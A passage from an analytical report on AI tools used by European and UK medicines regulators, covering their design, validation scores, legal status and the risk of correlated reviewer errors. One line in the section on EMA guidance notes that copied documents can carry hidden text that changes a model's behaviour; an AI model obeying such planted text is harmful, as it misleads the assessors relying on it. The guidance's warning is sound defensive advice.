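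Reviewers can type any request into Elsa, while Scientific Explorer runs the same set of questions on every letter in advance and stores the answers. This makes the European tool less flexible but easier to test, because staff can check the answers before anyone relies on them.

To test the tool, staff from the EMA and national agencies extracted the same information by hand from a set of documents and compared the results. The tool's F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. F1 combines precision (P), the share of extracted items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of correct items that the tool found:

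F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The European Medicines Agency calls these scores highly reliable, but it reports only F1, which combines precision and recall. If everything the tool extracted was correct, an F1 of 0.89 would mean a recall of 0.80 (0.89 ÷ 1.11), so the tool could be missing up to a fifth of the information. Staff also reworded the questions to raise the scores, and if they did the final scoring on the same documents, the tool will probably do worse on new ones.

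The scores measure only extraction, not whether a search finds the most useful letters or how much time it saves. The EMA is stricter about training than the FDA was when it launched Elsa. Users of the EMA's tool take a dedicated course before they start, and the agency strongly advises them to check the source documents.

The tool now also covers the EMA's public assessment reports on initial marketing applications, so assessors can see how colleagues evaluated a comparable drug. They still have to judge whether the precedent applies. For example, a trial without a comparison group may have been acceptable when a disease had no treatment, but may not be acceptable once a good treatment exists.

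### Sweden's shared toolbox

REGULUS is the closest European equivalent to Elsa. The Swedish Medical Products Agency added it in 2025 to the AI toolbox it shares with other EU regulators, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). *AI@MPA toolbox*, a presentation by Doyle, a data scientist at the Swedish agency, lists 24 agencies that use the toolbox, including the EMA and regulators in Germany, France and Italy.

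REGULUS has three assistants. One is an open chatbot for general questions and simple drafts. Another processes documents of up to about 75,000 words, so an assessor could upload a protocol and an investigator brochure and ask whether they are consistent. The third uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about EU and US rules from a document library. Doyle recommends it for finding information in specific documents but says it is "not good for horizontal comparisons". This is probably because it uses only a few passages at a time.

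The Swedish agency runs REGULUS itself on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A supplier or foreign government therefore could not cut off the agency's access overnight, the way access to Claude was cut off at HHS. REGULUS deletes uploaded documents immediately to protect confidential files, but this could make an error harder to investigate if the assessor did not record which version of a file the model had read.

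Doyle tells assessors to treat the model as a junior colleague. He suggests using it where an answer that is "90% right" is a good start, and avoiding it where the other 10% could be catastrophic. By that standard, it is suitable for meeting notes, but suitable for listing the stopping rules of a first trial in humans only if the assessor also reads the protocol. The presentation gives no error rate for REGULUS.

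An older tool in the set, M-RECON, finds the guidelines that apply to a company's file. Like Elsa's document search, it turns passages into vectors, but it measures the distance between every passage of the file and every passage of the guideline. It then averages the shortest distances, using as many as there are passages in the shorter document. For example, if a three-passage guideline's shortest distances from a longer file are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, and a guideline with three distances of 0.3 would rank higher. A guideline with one crucial, closely matching paragraph can therefore rank below one that is vaguely similar throughout. Doyle says the results help most when assessors are inexperienced or work across several fields of medicine. Those assessors may also be the least likely to notice a missing guideline.

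Another tool, SCHEMA, compares a new compound's structure with those of known drugs to give early hints about its safety. This could help an assessor decide which organs a protocol should monitor, but similar molecules can have very different toxic effects, so a compound's resemblance to a safe drug is only weak evidence that it is safe.

Becaris Publishing reports that the EU network had 27 AI tools in use in 2024, 14 of them from national agencies. In 2025 the network adopted a catalogue of its tools, mainly so that agencies could see and reuse each other's work. It also collected 61 possible uses from national agencies and plans to support those it prioritises with a shared library of tested prompts for drafting, summarising and checking documents. Agencies would need to test each shared prompt only once, but any gap in it would affect every agency that uses it.

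### Rules for European staff

The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) tell staff across its regulatory network to review all output, to check more closely when a mistake could do more harm, and to avoid automation bias. They advise staff to ask the model for exact quotations and compare them with the source. They also warn that copied documents can contain hidden text that changes the model's behaviour.

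Some of the advice is weaker. Asking the model to confirm its answer will not help much if the missing passage was never in its input. Staff need only "consider disclosing" AI use, and only when the output they use is mostly the model's work. If an AI summary left out a death and an assessor read it and then wrote the report in their own words, the assessor would have nothing to disclose.

Under the principles, staff should report severely biased or wrong output to the responsible team. The principles give the example of a meeting summary that presents criticism as support. If agencies collected these reports, they would have a record of real failures, but no such record appears to be public. The principles also let each agency decide whether to make training compulsory.

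The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national agencies have a joint data and AI workplan for 2026 to 2028. It provides for a roadmap of future AI guidance, including on clinical development and safety monitoring after approval. For the regulators' own work, the EMA expects to develop AI assistants that search different sources. The same report lists the validation and auditing of AI tools for regulatory assessment among the areas that need more research funding.

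### The EU AI Act and the EMA–FDA principles

The EU AI Act does not appear to treat tools like Scientific Explorer or REGULUS as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes hiring, policing, border control and deciding whether people qualify for public benefits. Assessing medicines is not on that list. The entry on public benefits and services concerns the eligibility of individuals, whereas drug applications normally come from companies.

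The European Medicines Agency's *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan*, a web page that the agency reorganised in November 2026, says the agency's AI governance is in line with the Act. It doesn't say how the agency classifies each tool.

The EU list is based on purpose, so a tool that drafted an entire safety assessment would also seem to escape the high-risk rules, however heavily assessors relied on it. The US rule for federal agencies could cover such a tool because it depends on whether AI output is a principal basis for a decision. Even for listed purposes, the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence the decision.

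Other parts of the Act still apply. Since February 2025, organisations that use AI have had to promote AI literacy among their staff, and the medicines network introduced general training in early 2026. The rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, mainly apply to the companies that make the models.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten joint principles for good AI practice in early 2026. According to the EMA, the principles guide the use of AI to generate evidence about medicines and to monitor them, from early research to safety surveillance. They do not set a testing standard for the regulators' own review tools. At a summit in October 2025, an international coalition of medicines regulators recognised the need to move towards globally agreed principles for the ethical use of AI in regulation. Until regulators agree on such principles, the EMA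 and FDA can ask companies for evidence about their AI without having committed to give each other the same evidence about the AI they use themselves.

### The UK's tools for trial applications

The MHRA decides whether trials may start in the UK, so its tools are the closest match to an FDA protocol check. Lee, Headley and colleagues (*Biopharmaceutical Report*, 2025) describe how the agency and a contractor, Informed Solutions, chose which tools to build. The MHRA assesses more than 5,000 trial applications a year, and most initial applications prompt objections that the sponsor must answer.

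The team quickly ruled out fully generative tools because it did not trust even the most advanced language models to be consistently accurate. It also decided that predicting the objections to a new application was too ambitious for a first project. Models have improved a great deal since those choices in 2024, but the MHRA at least started with the task and then considered which kind of AI suited it.

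Its Knowledge Hub searches past objections and assessment reports by meaning, so an assessor who is worried about a dosing plan can see how colleagues explained similar concerns. The search may also help assessors notice omissions. For example, an assessor who finds a past objection to missing liver tests may think to check for them. The search cannot reveal a danger that nobody has objected to before, and an assessor may copy an old objection that was wrong.

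The team also grouped more than 110,000 past objections by topic. The MHRA's published advice to sponsors already covered most of the common ones, but several were missing, and the agency began adding them. Assessors will find fewer faults if sponsors read the new advice.

The other tool, the GMP Compliance Checker, handles manufacturing documents. It extracts the factories and activities named in an application and compares them with the certificates that regulators have issued. The assessor sees the result with a confidence score and makes the decision.

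Lee and colleagues give conflicting figures for the time saved. They say in one passage that a check that took up to two hours takes less than a minute, and in another that checks that took two to three hours take under five minutes. The shorter time may leave out the assessor's own reading, but they do not explain the difference. They also do not report how often the tool accepts a factory that lacks the right certificate.

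They estimate that AI could save up to 180 working days a year in trial assessments. Spread over 5,000 applications, that is about 16 minutes each, assuming a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The total is less than one full-time employee's annual work, which is useful but small compared with the speed-up on the individual task.

### Why UK trial approvals became faster

In October 2025, the MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* reported a much larger gain, with the average approval time falling from 91 days to 41. Some of the press, including Computer Weekly's *AI halves clinical trial approval times*, credited AI with the whole improvement.

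The dates do not support the claim that AI caused the faster approvals. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* places the fall in approval times between 2018 and June 2025. The study behind the announcement covered 4,617 applications that the agency assessed between September 2023 and August 2024, before the team had finished its proof of concept. The press release says that AI was "now being introduced".

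The MHRA had made other changes that explain the fall better. It now reviews medicines and ethics in parallel, and some lower-risk trials can start after a 14-day notification. It was also recovering from earlier problems. *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* describes the loss of many experienced assessors and inspectors, with longer waits for a first response. An MHRA witness told the UK Parliament that the agency had faced a pandemic backlog, budget cuts and the loss of work-sharing with Europe at the same time. Recovery from those problems can explain improvement after 2022, but not why approvals were faster in 2025 than in 2018.

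Later figures will be hard to interpret too. MHRA's *Route B substantial modifications pilot* (2026) describes a separate attempt to cut reviews of changes to low-risk trials from 35 days to 14. The pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026, as the AI tools were coming into use. In April 2026, new rules extended the time sponsors have to answer the MHRA from 14 days to 60. If the 41-day average includes time waiting for sponsors, it could now rise even if assessors work faster.

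The share of applications assessed on time cannot rise any further. It was 99% for initial applications in the 2023–24 study, and the MHRA reports 100% for 2025–26, according to RQA (2026), an association for research quality professionals.

The MHRA is also trying AI on harder work. *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (2025) announced £1 million for ARISE, a pilot of AI for scientific advice, trial assessment and licensing. The agency planned to finish early development of the first three tools by September 2026. By the end of the year, it also aims to complete its first review of Phase 1 applications within 14 days. Assessors may therefore have to learn new tools with less time to check the output.

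### The tools compared

| Tool | Task | Stage | Published result | Human responsibility | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Explorer (EMA) | Search past advice and assessment reports | In use since 2024 | F1 of 0.89–0.94 for extraction | Assessors should verify the sources | Design, model supplier and validation method |
| REGULUS (Sweden) | Summarise and compare files; answer questions about rules | Available to EU regulators since 2025 | None found | Users must review the output | Design, limits and recommended uses |
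| Knowledge Hub (MHRA) | Search past objections to trials | Live by 2025 | Only a joint estimate of up to 180 days saved a year | Assessors decide | Design and reasons for building it |
| GMP Compliance Checker (MHRA) | Check factories against certificates | Live by 2025 | Hours reduced to minutes or less; no error rate | Assessors review each result and decide | Design and time savings |
| ARISE (MHRA) | Support advice, trial assessment and licensing | Pilot | None found | People make final decisions | Aims and funding |

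Canada and Australia have government-wide rules on disclosing the use of AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, which avoids some of the argument over whether the rules apply to an assistive tool. Before using a covered system, a federal department must assess the system's likely impact and publish the results. The directive alone does not show what Health Canada uses in drug reviews. Australia requires federal agencies to name officials accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. A general statement could satisfy that rule without giving an error rate for any tool.

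### Whether regulators catch one another's mistakes

If the FDA overlooks a problem, the EMA or the MHRA may still find it. That protection has limits even without AI. Regulators often read largely the same evidence, so none of them can find a result that the company left out of every application. A first trial in humans may also take place in only one country, so only one medicines regulator has to approve it.

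As with the layers of review inside the FDA, a second team helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two teams each miss a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two teams' misses. If each team misses 10% of faults and the misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If a shared AI tool cuts each team's misses to 6% but raises the correlation to 0.5, about 3.2% get past both. A tool can therefore help every user and still weaken the system, in this case by roughly tripling the faults that both teams miss. These figures are invented, and two human teams reading the same file would already have some misses in common.

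The regulators currently use different models. Scientific Explorer uses an OpenAI model, REGULUS uses open-weight models, and the FDA has moved Elsa towards Google's Gemini. The risk is greater inside the EU, where a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur may both use the Swedish toolbox. If M-RECON ranks an important guideline too low, both teams could receive the same incomplete list. One team could avoid this by using a different model or by reading the key safety sections before using any AI.

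The EU can also use its two-team system to estimate how many faults reviewers miss, without knowing the right answers in advance. Suppose one team finds 40 serious faults across a set of applications, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is 50 (40 × 30 ÷ 24). Together they found 46, so both teams missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same faults, so they should not use the same tool or see each other's work before finishing their own. The EU could also randomly choose which team uses AI and compare what the two find.

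Regulators weaken the check further when they rely on each other's reports. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* examined applications for new drugs in South Africa, whose regulator can shorten its review when another authority has already assessed a drug. The study analysed the manufacturing and quality reviews of 72 applications, and 43 of those reviews were shortened. The MHRA can also rely on approvals by the FDA, the EMA and several other regulators when it licenses a drug.

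It makes sense for an agency with few specialists to rely on another regulator's report, because repeating every analysis would delay good drugs. But the agency can then miss whatever the report left out, as a senior FDA reviewer can by reading only the primary reviewer's memo. The regulator that wrote the report could reduce this risk by marking the parts for which its assessors relied on an AI summary, so that the other agency knows which original documents to check.
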